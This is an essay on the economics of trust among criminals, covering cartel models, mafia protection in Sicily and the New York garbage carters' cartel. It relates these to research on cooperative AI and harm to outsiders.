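# Criminal Organizations and Illicit Markets as Evidence That Trust Infrastructure Enables Harmful Cooperation

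## The claim, and why crime is a test of it

Most deals require one person to rely on another for something that comes later, such as a payment, a delivery or a share of the profit. In lawful business a court can enforce the promise, but if two robbers plan a job together and one keeps all the loot, the other cannot sue. Both would gain from the job, but if each of them foresees this problem, the job may never happen. Economists and sociologists have studied for decades how criminals get around the problem, partly out of interest in crime and partly to learn what happens to people outside a group when its members become able to rely on each other's promises.

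At least one robber did try the courts. In 1725 an English highwayman, John Everet, asked the Court of Exchequer to make his partner, Joseph Williams, hand over a fair share of their takings. His lawyers described the robberies as a trade in watches, swords and horses, which the partners had acquired on Hounslow Heath at very low prices. The court threw the claim out and fined the two solicitors £50 each. (No report from the time survives; the story comes from a law book of 1802.)

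Everet lacked the right to be sued, which the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) picked out in *The Strategy of Conflict* from the textbook list of a corporation's legal privileges. Few people would lend money to a company they could not sue, so this right is in effect the power to make a promise.

Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, model the robbers' problem as a laboratory game. Each of two players decides whether to trust the other or stay out. If either stays out, both keep €4.50. If both trust, a coin toss decides who guards the loot. The guard can share it, which gives each player €6.50, or run off with €8.50, in which case the other loses €1. A player who expects the guard to run, whoever the guard is, would get €3.75 on average (half of €8.50, less half of €1), which is less than the €4.50 from staying out. So two purely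 selfish players stay out, and each forgoes the extra €2 that a believable promise to share would have brought.

### The tools

In this game, any penalty above €2 for running off makes sharing the better choice. *Trust infrastructure* is any arrangement that makes promises believable, by a penalty or in some other way, and it comes in a few common forms.

- A *deposit* is money that a party hands over in advance and forfeits by cheating, that is, by breaking the agreement for private gain. Tenants pay one to their landlords against damage.
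- In *escrow*, a third party holds the payment itself until both sides have done what they promised. House buyers often pay this way, with a lawyer or agent holding the money until the title changes hands.
- A *guarantor* is a third party who vouches for a deal and punishes whoever breaks it. A builders' association plays this part when it vouches for its members and expels one who takes a customer's money and disappears.
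- A *reputation system* is a record of past conduct that possible partners can see, so that cheating today costs business later. Seller ratings on eBay are the familiar case.
- *Monitoring* lets the parties check whether the other side has performed, as when a courier photographs the parcel on the doorstep.
- An *enforceable contract* is an agreement that a court will uphold, such as a bank loan.

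Robbers can use all of these except the last. They might each leave €3 with an older criminal they both respect, or let him hold the loot until they divide it.

The penalties depend on monitoring, which is easy to overlook because it is not itself a punishment. In Schelling's example, a man sells his vote in a secret election. The buyer cannot see how he voted and may have to base the payment on something visible, such as whether the candidate won.

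All of these tools can serve as *commitment devices*, which are ways to bind oneself to a future action so that others can rely on it. They differ in who has to take part. A single person can hand over a deposit, while a contract requires the consent of everyone who signs it. None of them requires the consent of an *outsider*, someone who is affected by the deal but is not a party to it and has no say in it.

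### The claim and the opposing hypothesis

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research programme on how AI could help people and machines cooperate. Much of it concerns trust infrastructure, including better rating systems, contracts that software carries out, and mediators that both sides can trust. The programme quickly received funding. According to a GovAI web summary with the same title, the paper led to a $15 million foundation for work on these problems.

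In section 5.1 they write that better cooperation helps those who cooperate but may harm the people the group leaves out. Their first example is that cryptocurrencies, the "darkweb" (websites that hide the identity of their operators and visitors) and its reputation systems help criminals cooperate, which can harm society. They also give the examples of bidders who rig an auction, interest groups that work together to capture wealth instead of producing it, and countries whose growing unity puts their rivals at risk.

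Several of these are cases of *collusion*, which here means that parties cooperate at the expense of others and keep to the arrangement because they expect cheats to be punished. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also includes secrecy in the usual meaning of the word. Secrecy makes colluders harder to catch, but it matters less to the person who pays the inflated price, who would be no better off if the sellers had fixed it in public.

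The idea predates its application to AI. In *Mafia*, an essay on distrust in southern Italy, Gambetta (2000) counted the mafia among the groups whose internal trust the public has an interest in breaking down.

Dafoe and colleagues claim only that cooperation "may" harm the people it excludes and that criminal reputation systems "can be" harmful. For the criminal example they cite one study, *Order without Law* by Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), which looked at a *darknet market*, an anonymous online marketplace with ratings and escrow that sells mostly drugs. According to a summary by NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute, sellers with better ratings charged more and sold faster. This finding doesn't show whether the trade hurts anyone besides the buyers and sellers. The example also fits awkwardly with a claim about excluded people, because the person most obviously at risk from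 heroin is the buyer, who is a party to the deal. The outsiders are the buyer's family and anyone the buyer robs to pay for the drug.

Dafoe and colleagues also offer an opposing hypothesis in section 5.4, that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend on balance to make people in general better off. They support it in three ways.

They argue that, by definition, cooperation benefits the cooperators directly, while harm to excluded people is only a second-order effect. If many people become better at cooperating, they find it plausible that the direct benefits will often outweigh the harms, though they grant that this depends on the setting. That is a large concession, because "second-order" describes an effect's place in a chain of causes, and such an effect can be any size. Ten extortionists who learn to trust each other may gain much less than the neighbourhood's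 shopkeepers lose, including the losses from shops that close.

Their next argument is about coercion, since whatever makes a promise credible can often make a threat credible too. They expect gains in coercive skill largely to cancel out. When two chess players both train, neither pulls far ahead, and leaders with nuclear weapons have been much more careful in dealing with each other. Gains in cooperative skill, by contrast, add up, because everyone does better with more capable partners. This seems right where both sides improve, but when a gang becomes better organised, the shopkeeper it threatens may be no better able to resist.

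The remaining argument is that, historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones, both in biology (single cells to multicellular organisms) and in human affairs (tribes to cities to states). This is rather weak evidence, because the examples are all structures that won. The pattern is also compatible with a great deal of harm along the way. By Gambetta's account, the Sicilian mafia sustained itself for over a century in a situation where each person acted rationally and the collective result was disastrous. He describes the trust involved as a positional good, meaning that more of it on one side leaves less on another. If that is the usual pattern, gains in cooperative skill within separate groups do not simply sum to a gain for society.

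The claim and the hypothesis can both be true. A tool can do serious damage in the hands of a few people and still do more good than harm once everybody has it, so the disagreement is about who acquires the tool and whom they use it on. Dafoe and colleagues look for kinds of tool that tend to do more good than harm. They suggest that reputation systems and trusted mediators may favour honesty over deception, and that devices which need several parties' consent, such as contracts, may be safer than those one party can set up alone. Evidence from crime bears directly on both suggestions, because ratings can keep a seller of stolen card details honest with his customers without protecting the cardholders, and robbers can all consent to a pact that harms their victims.

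### What crime can reveal, and what it hides

In lawful trade, courts, ratings, habit and friendship all operate at once, so it is hard to tell which of them keeps people honest. Criminals have to cooperate without the courts. According to the catalogue description of Gambetta's book *Codes of the underworld*, people who plan crimes can neither advertise freely nor turn to formal institutions to settle disputes and certify quality. A reviewer of the book, in Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2010), called the mafia a hard case for theories of trust because criminals have every incentive to lie and being known as criminals gives them little credibility, so it is puzzling that they work together at all. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, in *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade*, see illegal online trade as an ideal case for much the same reason. The buyers are anonymous and cannot inspect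 the goods, so if they buy anyway, something other than the law must give them reason to trust the seller.

Some of the substitutes are strange and would go unnoticed in ordinary commerce. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence but cannot make the promise believable. Schelling's solution was for the prisoner to confess to a blackmailable act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the secret serves as a hostage. An article from the RCMP, Canada's federal police, recalls the ceremony in which a member of the British parliament stays at Buckingham Palace as a token hostage until the monarch returns safely, and describes how criminals get the same effect from knowing about each other's violence. Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) links this to Schelling's earlier point, since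 two people who can each report the other have created a functional equivalent of the right to be sued.

Policing complicates the test. Criminals cannot rely on the courts, but they also face detectives trying to wreck their rating systems, which honest traders do not. When a tool fails among criminals, it may have failed because it was a poor tool or because somebody attacked it. Only the first would suggest that the tool would also fail in lawful use.

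In nearly all research on organised crime, the evidence is skewed because researchers mostly see groups that the police caught or that lasted long enough to become known. Active mafiosi make poor interview subjects, as Washington Monthly notes, citing Gambetta. Small groups that fell apart in their first month because someone ran off with the money leave hardly any trace.

Studying only the groups that survived can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 gangs form, 900 of them appoint a guarantor, and guarantors make no difference, so that one gang in ten survives either way. A researcher who studies the 100 survivors will find guarantors in 90 of them and may conclude that gangs need a guarantor to last. The researcher would have to study the failed gangs to discover the mistake, since 90 per cent of those had guarantors too. Gambetta expects some real selection of this kind, arguing that competition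 for monopoly probably weeds out the less organised clusters of mafiosi. Groups that lasted are therefore likely to make trust infrastructure look more effective than it is. Groups that the police broke up through informers may make it look less effective, because trust within them failed.

Reuter and Tonry (2020) complain in *Organized Crime* that books, films and the news make criminal organisations look larger than life, when they are not enormously profitable. These organisations can be lethal, but they can also sometimes be of practical use to ordinary law-abiding people, so not all outsiders necessarily lose.

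### Three questions for the evidence

"Criminals use ratings, and criminals do harm" is a much weaker statement than "ratings cause harm". Getting from one to the other takes answers to three separate questions:

1. Does the tool raise cooperation among the partners?
2. Does that cooperation harm outsiders?
3. Would the harm have happened without the tool?

Evidence on cooperation among the partners is the easiest to find, because deals leave records, but it needs careful interpretation. Well-rated sellers may charge more because of their ratings, or because they sell better goods, which their customers would have discovered even without the ratings.

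Harm to outsiders has to be looked for separately, in the prices customers pay, victims' losses and deaths. It will vary with the kind of deal. When competitors fix a price, the agreement exists to make customers pay more. When a drug seller delivers what he advertised, third parties could end up better or worse off, and a gang that keeps its promise not to fight another gang may even spare bystanders.

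The comparison with a world that lacks the tool is the hardest of the three, because nobody observes that world. *Dark net drug markets* argues that online markets avoid coordination problems that hampered earlier illegal markets, which makes their structure more efficient than that of conventional drug dealing. Even if that is correct, a buyer who would otherwise have bought the same drug on the street adds nothing to the total harm by buying it online, and may reduce it if the street market was violent. If many buyers are like this, a count of everything sold on the site would greatly overstate what the ratings and escrow were responsible for. Gambetta and Przepiorka's robbers are at the other extreme. They stay at home unless they can trust each other, so a device that lets them do so is responsible for the entire robbery. To find out where a real gang or market lies between these extremes,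 researchers need cases in which the tool appeared or disappeared while the criminals, their customers and the police stayed much the same.

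## What the theory says about partners and outsiders

Nobody can observe the same sellers and customers both with and without the tool, but an economic model makes that comparison possible. A small example of price fixing shows how a penalty for cheating affects the partners and everyone else.

### Two sellers who fix a price

Two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. At a price of P, customers buy 20 − P units per period. If the firms compete, each undercuts the other until the price reaches zero. At that price, customers buy 20 units and neither firm earns anything. The firms could instead form a *cartel*, a group of competitors who agree to restrict competition. Their joint profit, P × (20 − P), is highest at a price of 10, where they sell 10 units and earn 100 per period, or 50 each.

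A customer's gain from a purchase is the difference between the most they would have paid and the price. These gains add up to 200 at a price of zero (the area of a triangle, 20 × 20 / 2) and only 50 at a price of 10 (10 × 10 / 2), so the cartel costs customers 150 per period. The firms receive 100 of that. Nobody receives the other 50, which is the value of the ten units that customers now go without. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) starts from the same division. The customers deal with both firms but are outsiders to the firms' agreement.

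Each firm is tempted to cheat because, by charging slightly less than 10, it can take nearly the whole market and earn about 100 instead of 50. Suppose the partner notices after k periods and competes from then on, so the cheat earns nothing more. Whether cheating pays then depends on k and on d, the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. With d = 0.9, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 today. The weight is low if the owners are impatient, or if the police may well close the business before the next period.

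A firm that keeps to the agreement earns

50 + 50d + 50d² + … = 50 / (1 − d).

A firm that cheats earns 100 for k periods and then nothing, which is worth

100 × (1 − d^k) / (1 − d).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 50 ≥ 100 × (1 − d^k), which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/2. If the partner notices after one period, d must be at least 0.50. If the partner takes four periods to notice, d must be at least 0.84, because the cheat collects the extra profit for longer and is punished later.

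Firms with d = 0.8 can keep up the agreement if cheating goes unnoticed for three periods (0.8³ is about 0.51), but not if it goes unnoticed for four (0.8⁴ is about 0.41). Monitoring that caught cheating one period sooner could therefore let them sustain the agreement, which would cost their customers 150 in every period.

A deposit can also make the agreement hold between firms that care little about the future. Suppose k = 1 and d = 0.3. Honesty is then worth 50 / 0.7, or about 71, and cheating is worth 100, so a firm gains about 29 by cheating. If each firm leaves a deposit of 29 with a guarantor and loses it at once on cheating, honesty becomes the better choice. This assumes that the guarantor sees the cheating as it happens and that an honest firm gets the deposit back at full value, for example when the business closes. If the firm lost the deposit a period later, the deposit would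 have to be about 95, because the firm counts next period's loss at 0.3 of its size.

Two deposits of 29 are enough to sustain a price that costs customers 150 each period, and the guarantor never keeps any of the deposit money as long as the firms keep to their agreement.

At d = 0.6, however, the same deposit changes nothing, because the firms would have kept to the agreement without it. An investigator would find the same deposits, high price and loss to customers in both cases, even though the deposits cause the harm only in the earlier case.

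*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) defines collusion in a way that fits this example. The paper is mainly about learning algorithms that arrive at high prices without any agreement, but its definition also covers people. It requires that the gain from deviating is no larger than the loss from punishment, and that a third party is worse off than if each player had made its best choice in a single round. With k = 1, the two firms gain 50 from cheating and lose 50d / (1 − d) from punishment, so they meet the first condition when d is at least 0.50, the same threshold as before. They meet the second because customers get 50 instead of 200.

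By this definition, a truce between two gangs isn't collusion if it leaves bystanders better off, even if the punishment for breaking it is brutal. That seems to me the right use of the word, but the definition combines the welfare of all third parties into one number, so somebody still has to decide whom to count and how to weigh a shopkeeper's broken window against a customer's higher bill.

### How a pact reaches outsiders

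Pacts among criminals can change the lives of outsiders in three ways, which often occur together.

Some harmful activities are possible only when the partners trust each other. The clearest example is the robbers who stay at home for fear of being double-crossed. In *From Wild West to the Godfather*, Anderson and Bandiera (2001) expect something similar in illegal trades such as drugs, which may grow when a mafia enforces deals.

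In other cases the partners were already active, and their rivalry made outsiders safer or richer. Customers of the two firms paid nothing extra while the firms undercut each other, and they lost that protection when the rivalry ended.

The remaining effect is good for outsiders. Rivals who cannot trust each other may fight, and the fighting can harm bystanders. A pact that stops the fighting prevents this harm.

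That benefit can outweigh the harm. Suppose the two firms undercut each other and also burn down each other's warehouses, and the fires cost the neighbours 200 per period. An agreement that ends the price war and the fires costs customers 150 and saves the neighbours 200, so outsiders gain 50 overall. If the agreement prevents only half of the fire damage, the neighbours save 100 and outsiders lose 50 overall. Customers lose 150 in both cases, and the agreement doesn't require the neighbours to compensate them.

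For gangs that sell protection, the case for peace may be stronger than it appears from these numbers. Skaperdas (2001), in *The political economy of organized crime*, argues that such gangs compete by arming themselves rather than by lowering their prices. Each defends a local monopoly with guns and can charge the people on its turf whatever it likes. More competition therefore means more money spent on fighting and less on anything useful. Kumar and Skaperdas (2008), in *On the Economics of Organized Crime*, likewise call this predatory competition harmful. If Skaperdas is right, residents were already paying the monopoly price before the truce, so the truce did not end any price competition that had benefited them.

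Skaperdas nevertheless doubts that the community would see much of the savings if gangs cooperated. This is a fair worry about the money saved on weapons, because the gangs can keep it. It applies less to stray bullets, because fewer shootings make bystanders safer whether or not the gangs want to share anything. But gangs could also use the men and money freed by a truce to extort more shops, which would undo some of the benefit. Skaperdas adds that cooperation between gangs often depends on particular leaders and breaks down when they are gone.

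### Landowners who deflect thieves onto each other

The partners need not intend any harm. In *Land Reform, the Market for Protection* (Bandiera 2002), landowners make a deal with the mafia to stop bandits from robbing them.

The setting is nineteenth-century Sicily. Bandiera cites an estimate that the number of large landowners rose from about 2,000 when feudalism was abolished in 1812 to 20,000 by 1860. The whole island usually had fewer than 350 policemen, and former guards of the feudal lords offered the new owners protection. Bandiera also compares her theory with data on Sicilian towns, but readers can understand the mechanism without them.

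In her model the number of bandits is fixed and they prefer unprotected land, so each landowner who buys protection diverts them to someone else's. As an illustration, suppose that ten farms each earn 10 a year and that bandits rob four of them every year, taking everything. Without protection, each farm has a 40 per cent chance of being robbed and keeps 6 on average. The first landowner to buy protection is safe because the bandits have enough other farms to rob, but they still rob four farms, now out of nine, so the risk for each of those nine rises to 44 per cent.

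The more neighbours buy protection, the worse it gets for the rest. Once nine have bought it, the bandits are certain to rob the tenth farm and three of the protected ones. If the tenth landowner also buys, everyone is back at a 40 per cent risk of robbery. If protection costs 3, it is worth buying however many others have bought it, because it saves the buyer at least 4. So all ten buy it, and each ends up with 3 instead of 6.

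Bandiera's mafia can charge even more than this. Landowners offer it payments that depend on who else gets protection, and it accepts the combination that pays it most. In the example, protecting the tenth farm raises the risk to the other nine from a third to 40 per cent, which costs each of their owners about 0.67. Together they would pay 6 to have the tenth landowner left out, so he has to offer 6 to be protected. Every landowner is in the same position, so the mafia can take 6 from each and leave them with nothing.

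Dividing the land raises the mafia's income because it gives each landowner neighbours to bid against. Under Bandiera's formula, the mafia would earn nothing if one person owned all ten farms, 40 in total if two people owned them, and 60 if three or more did. Its income stops rising at three owners because each additional landowner does less damage to the others.

The mafia also has a reason to leave some income unprotected, because theft keeps up the demand for protection. When Bandiera's model lets the mafia choose how much land income to protect, it chooses a share of (n − 1)/n for n landowners, or 90 per cent for ten. She notes that the mafia might even commission a few robberies itself. In a related result from Anderson and Bandiera's model, a mafia with a monopoly always gains by preying on people who have not bought protection.

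Deals that people sign freely can still leave all of them worse off. In Bandiera's model, each landowner gains by buying protection, given what the others do, yet all of them would prefer that nobody bought it. She contrasts this with theories of the state in which people accept a ruler only because they are all better off than in anarchy. Each landowner agrees to his own contract but has no say in his neighbours' contracts, so the consent that Dafoe and colleagues value in contracts does not protect him from the harm his neighbours' contracts cause.

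The landowners also have too little trust infrastructure. If they could bind each other not to hire the mafia, each of them would keep 6. Skaperdas explains why victims rarely manage this. Shopkeepers could in principle patrol their own streets, but organising the patrols takes effort, and each shopkeeper would rather leave the work to the others. Facing Al Capone's gunmen is also much harder than deterring a petty thief.

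In Anderson and Bandiera's theory, bandits shift to robbing people who cannot afford protection, and neither the mafia nor its rich customers have a reason to care. A government that cared about the poor might protect less of the most valuable property, so the rich may prefer the mafia even when a capable state is available.

How far this generalises depends on what thieves do when they meet resistance. Protection harms the neighbours if thieves go next door, but helps them if thieves give up. A visible burglar alarm may send the burglar to another house, whereas hidden tracking devices in many cars make stealing any car riskier. Bandiera discusses a 1997 model by Grossman in which thieves succeed less often as total spending on protection rises, so each producer's spending benefits the others. The two models predict opposite effects on outsiders because they make different assumptions about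 the thieves, and theory alone is not enough to determine which model applies.

### Would a criminal monopoly do less harm?

Economists usually object to monopolies because they sell too little, but selling less may be a good thing if the product is harmful. This is the best-known idea in the economist James Buchanan's essay *Defense of Organized Crime* (1972), usually cited in its 1973 version. He also argued that extra police spending eventually brings smaller reductions in crime, and that at this point it is cheaper for the police to watch a few large groups than many small ones.

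Suppose every unit the two firms sell does h of damage to bystanders, as when a drug buyer steals to pay for his habit. The firms sell 20 units under competition and 10 under the cartel, so the cartel reduces the damage by 10h. Bystanders are better off at any positive h. Customers lose 150, so bystanders and customers taken together are better off only if h is above 15. If the firms' profits count as well, the net loss from the cartel is 50, and h only needs to be above 5.

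So how we judge the same cartel depends on whose welfare we count. Many people would give no weight to drug dealers' profits, but fewer would ignore the customers. Some would say that an addict who buys less because of the higher price is better off, which the triangle of customer gains cannot measure.

In this case trust infrastructure helps bystanders, because it stops sellers from cheating on the cartel by selling more. If the police destroyed the deposits and sales doubled, bystanders would be worse off.

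Schelling had looked at criminal monopoly earlier, and *Time* reported his complaint then that economists had neglected racketeering. The Harvard Crimson's *Crime and Economics*, a collection of excerpts from his work, includes the point that a criminal monopoly could discipline its members and would take account of harms that small operators ignore. A small dealer who shoots a rival, for example, may prompt a police crackdown on every dealer in the city but suffer only a fraction of the losses. A monopolist has more reason to forbid the shooting because he would suffer all of them.

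He was less inclined to take the monopoly as given. In the Harvard Crimson excerpts, he argued that black markets depend on the law, because without a ban legitimate firms would compete the profits away. There must be an "optimum degree of enforcement" from the criminals' point of view, since too little leaves nothing worth monopolising and perfect enforcement leaves no business at all. Legal liquor overwhelmed the bootleggers in the early 1930s, and a ban on insulin could hand that trade to organised crime. Comparing a criminal monopoly only with criminal competition therefore leaves out the possibility of a legal market.

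Schelling also defined organised crime as a monopoly maintained through extortion, in *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?* (1976), and this definition makes Buchanan's bargain look worse. The cartel in the example keeps its price up with a deposit, but a syndicate that does so by threatening newcomers causes harm that a comparison of sales does not include.

*Defending organized crime?* (Backhaus, 1979) is the most direct reply to Buchanan. It argues that a syndicate can enforce agreements more cheaply than many small criminals can, because it needs only one trust infrastructure, a single set of enforcers and a single reputation, for many deals, and that these lower costs are likely to lead to more crime.

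The worked example can include both forces if small sellers spend c per unit guarding against each other and a syndicate spends nothing. Competing sellers then charge c and sell 20 − c units, while the syndicate still sells 10. With c = 4, competing sellers sell 16 units, and Buchanan is right that monopoly produces less. With c = 14, they sell only 6, and a syndicate raises sales to 10. Output is the same in both cases at c = 10, where guarding costs reduce the small sellers' sales by as much as monopoly pricing reduces the syndicate's.

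I don't think either side can win this argument without knowing c. Buchanan's case is stronger in trades where small sellers manage well on their own, and Backhaus's is stronger where they can hardly do business unless someone enforces their deals.

Sisk (1982), in *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly*, re-examined the argument for monopoly by treating corrupt police as suppliers to criminals in "victimless" trades such as gambling. A syndicate may be able to buy protection from arrest on better terms than small operators can, which would also lower its costs. Backhaus (1980), who did not reject the idea altogether, argued in a sequel, *Kein Aufruf zur Verteidigung des organisierten Verbrechens*, that encouraging certain forms of organised crime could reduce other crimes enough for crime to fall overall.

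### Records that help both newcomers and cartels

The same tool can weaken a cartel by letting in new competitors and strengthen it by making cheating easier to see. *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2019) shows how this can happen on a *blockchain*, a record that many computers keep and update together. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically when its conditions are met.

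Smart contracts benefit new firms. Customers cannot tell an honest newcomer with no track record from a fraud, so they stay with established sellers. If a smart contract refunds them automatically when the goods do not arrive, they no longer need to know the newcomer's history. More firms can then enter the market, and prices fall.

Cartels benefit from a common record of transactions. In an ordinary market, a seller with few customers this week cannot easily tell whether his partner has undercut him or demand was low. But the computers that keep a common record have to share information about transactions. If the sellers run those computers, they learn more about total trade, and a price cut becomes harder to hide.

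In the worked example, these changes have opposite effects. If a third firm enters and joins the cartel, each member's share falls from 50 to about 33, while a firm that cheats can still take 100. The condition for the agreement to hold rises from d^k ≥ 1/2 to d^k ≥ 2/3. Suppose the two original firms needed four periods to notice cheating, and the shared record cuts this to one. The required d falls from 0.84 to 0.67, even though there are now three firms, so firms with d = 0.75 become able to collude. But if the original firms could already detect cheating within one period, the record doesn't help them, and the newcomer raises the required d from 0.50 to 0.67, so firms with d = 0.6 can no longer collude.

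Catalini and Tucker (2018), in *Antitrust and Costless Verification*, also expect both very competitive digital markets and easier collusion. Cong and He suggest that regulators could separate the people who keep the record from those who trade on it, which would preserve the refunds but stop sellers from seeing their rivals' business.

It also matters who may keep the record. On some blockchains, the record-keepers are a fixed group of known parties. *Blockchain Economics* finds that such a group can collude because its members have future profits to lose, but that this kind of punishment cannot work if anyone is free to join. The same applies to the two firms, whose agreement rests on the threat of losing 50 per period. That threat would not deter them if newcomers would take those profits anyway.

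### What the models assume and cannot settle

A price-fixing agreement can last if d^k ≥ 1/2, but meeting this condition does not guarantee that one will form. Even at d = 0.9, two self-interested firms can also end up competing in every period, because neither gains by raising its price alone. Finding that criminals have the tools to collude is therefore not enough to show that they do.

The example's assumptions also make it easier for the cartel to hold together. Both firms know d and k, neither mistakes bad luck for cheating, and they never reconcile after a betrayal. Real partners might prefer to forgive each other and return to a price of 10, but if they expect to do that, they have less to lose by cheating.

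The guarantor holds 58 and could also disappear with it. Skaperdas sees this as the basic puzzle of protection, since the guns meant to defend a customer can be turned on him. Bandiera avoids this puzzle by assuming that the mafia already has its reputation from its members' earlier work as armed guards.

Her model also holds the income from land fixed, which may leave out much of the harm. She notes the common view that the mafia discouraged investment in western Sicily because it would have taken much of the return. More productive farming would have brought workers to live on the land and given poor peasants less reason to steal, and both changes would have reduced the demand for protection.

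Whether a criminal pact helps or hurts outsiders depends on values assumed in the models, such as the damage from each unit sold, the cost of doing business without a syndicate and the share of violence that a truce prevents. Small changes in any of these can turn a helpful pact into a harmful one, so the only way to determine a pact's effect in a particular trade is to measure them there.

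## Case studies of mafias and prison gangs

Most of what researchers know about criminal guarantors comes from close studies of a few places, especially Sicily, New York, Japan and California's prisons. These studies rarely measure the harm to outsiders reliably, but they show what a guarantor does for his clients and who is harmed as a result.

### A guarantor in the horse market

Gambetta (1993), in *Sicilian Mafia*, describes the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. Mafiosi may also smuggle drugs or trade cattle, but in his view selling protection is what makes them mafiosi. Skaperdas quotes his list of their clients, which includes landowners, doctors and shopkeepers as well as purse snatchers and arms dealers. Purse snatchers had a use for a private enforcer because they could not take disputes to court. Landowners could, but they also had a use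 for one because Sicilians had been unable to rely on the law since at least the sixteenth century.

In his earlier essay, Gambetta explains the service with a Neapolitan coachman's complaint from 1863. A member of the camorra, the Neapolitan counterpart of the mafia, used to watch over horse sales and take a tip from both buyer and seller. The coachman remembered him as "a great gentleman". After the man was jailed, the coachman had to buy without him and got a horse that slipped on slopes and ran into a flock of sheep.

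Suppose a sound horse is worth 100 to a coachman and 70 to its owner, while a bad one is worth 20 to the coachman and 10 to its owner. If half the horses are bad and the coachman cannot tell which, he will pay at most 60. Owners of sound horses then keep them, and only bad ones are left for sale. A guarantor can make it possible to sell a sound horse. If the price is 85 and each side tips him 5, buyer and seller both gain 10.

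The coachman did not explain how the guarantor kept sellers honest. Gambetta presumes that his reputation for toughness was enough.

The seller's tip may pay both for being trusted, which also benefits the buyer, and for being chosen over other sellers, since a guarantor who sends customers to one seller takes them away from the rest. The guarantor could vouch for every honest seller and let customers compare horses and prices, but Gambetta gives three reasons why he doesn't. If his guarantee covered everyone, sellers could benefit without paying his fee. He could not check every sale, and a bad horse sold under his guarantee would damage his reputation. Buyers might also come to think that sellers were honest without him, and stop needing him.

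The coachman had also once sold a blind horse as a good one with his protector's help. The buyer was outside their arrangement and lost money because it worked. Gambetta suggests that such frauds may be useful to a guarantor as "regulated injections of distrust into the market", since they remind everybody what happens to people without protection. In the example, the guarantor earns 10 per sale only as long as buyers cannot trust sellers directly.

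Sellers the guarantor leaves out cannot win customers back with better horses or lower prices, so they have to find their own protector or become violent themselves. Gambetta therefore expects the damage to spread well beyond the horse market and include murders, poor goods and the emigration of able people. The coachman's story illustrates the mechanism, but it is one man's complaint and does not show how often guarantors helped honest sales or fraud.

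### Violence and a name

A guarantor must be able to punish, but Mises Daily's *Should We Love or Loathe the Mafia?* quotes a passage from Gambetta's book that calls violence "a means, not an end." Violence is risky and takes resources, so a guarantor does better if people simply expect it. Leopoldo Franchetti, a Tuscan landowner who studied Sicily in 1876, wrote *basta la fama* ("the fame is enough"). Many mafiosi began their careers with violent acts and afterwards relied on the reputation those acts gave them.

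When members of an organisation share a reputation, individual members can be careless with it. Thompson (2022) describes this problem in the American mafia, whose low profile was valuable to every member. A gangster who settled a private quarrel by murder could attract a police investigation, and most of the harm fell on his colleagues. Schelling's argument that a criminal monopoly would restrain such killings therefore holds only if its leaders can control the members who commit them.

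### The garbage cartel in New York

Mafiosi have also sold their services to groups of lawful firms that wanted to stop competing with each other. In *Conspiracy among the many*, Gambetta and Reuter (1996) combine their separate case studies from Sicily and the United States and conclude that this was the most important kind of protection in legitimate industries. Independent firms divided the market and paid racketeers to enforce the division. Gambetta and Reuter argue that in some and perhaps most circumstances, the owners of the coerced firms gained more than anyone else.

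Reuter (1984), in *Regulating Rackets*, describes one such arrangement in detail. New York City collected household rubbish itself, but shops, hotels and offices had to hire private firms, known as carters. About 300 carters operated some 800 trucks. The largest had fewer than 20, and a fifth had only one.

The carters treated each customer as the property of whoever had served that address first, and they did not compete for one another's customers. If two carters claimed the same customer, their trade association's grievance committee examined their ledgers to see who had been there first. The loser had to hand the customer back, provide another one worth about the same, or pay a fixed multiple of the monthly bill.

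Two carters cheated by writing false ledger pages and scuffing them to look old. After the committee caught them, it began to require outside documents such as bills, which were harder to fake.

A mafia member sat on the Brooklyn committee, according to an investigation the district attorney announced in 1974. He favoured his own associates when he had an interest in a case, but he usually had none, and informants described most rulings as fairly objective. One informant with two decades in the trade had never heard of a carter who disobeyed. Reuter thinks the implied threat of force explains this, because legal cartels with many members usually collapse when some members become impatient.

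A Senate committee found in the 1950s that the racketeers controlled a local branch of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, and used it to punish carters who broke ranks. The racketeers also set up "whip" companies, which took those carters' customers by offering artificially low prices.

Extending the two-firm example to more firms shows why 300 carters needed an enforcer. With n equal firms, the condition for keeping the agreement is d^k ≥ 1 − 1/n, where d is the weight on next period's profit and k is the number of periods before anyone notices cheating. For 300 firms, d^k must be at least about 0.997. The formula exaggerates the temptation to cheat because it assumes a cheat could take the whole market, and a carter with one truck could not serve the whole city. Even so, the fear of a price war would probably not have been enough to hold so many firms together.

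In *Organizing Crime*, Leeson and Rogers explain why the members of a criminal cartel might let only one man punish cheats. Violence deters cheating more than a fine does, but it can't be undone after a mistake. If every member could attack suspected cheats, a single error might start a war among all of them. Giving a boss sole authority to punish reduces this danger, though he may also abuse his power over the members. The racketeer who bent the committee's rulings to favor his friends abused his power in this way on a small scale.

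### What the customers paid

The best evidence of the cartel's strength is the price carters paid each other for customers. In 1979 a firm called New York Carting pleaded guilty to charges that included attempted bribery and lost its licence. Its trucks and other physical assets were worth less than $1 million, but it sold out for more than $10 million, with many customers priced at about forty times their monthly bill. In a competitive market, rivals could have waited for the firm to close and then offered its customers a better price. The buyers paid because they expected other carters not to compete for the customers they had bought.

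Reuter used these sales to estimate the overcharge. He assumed, generously, that a customer would be worth ten months' revenue in a competitive market, and attributed the remaining thirty months' revenue to the cartel. The industry billed about $10 million a month in 1980, so the cartel was worth about $300 million to its members. At an annual return of 12 per cent, that implies $36 million a year in excess charges, or 30 per cent of all billings.

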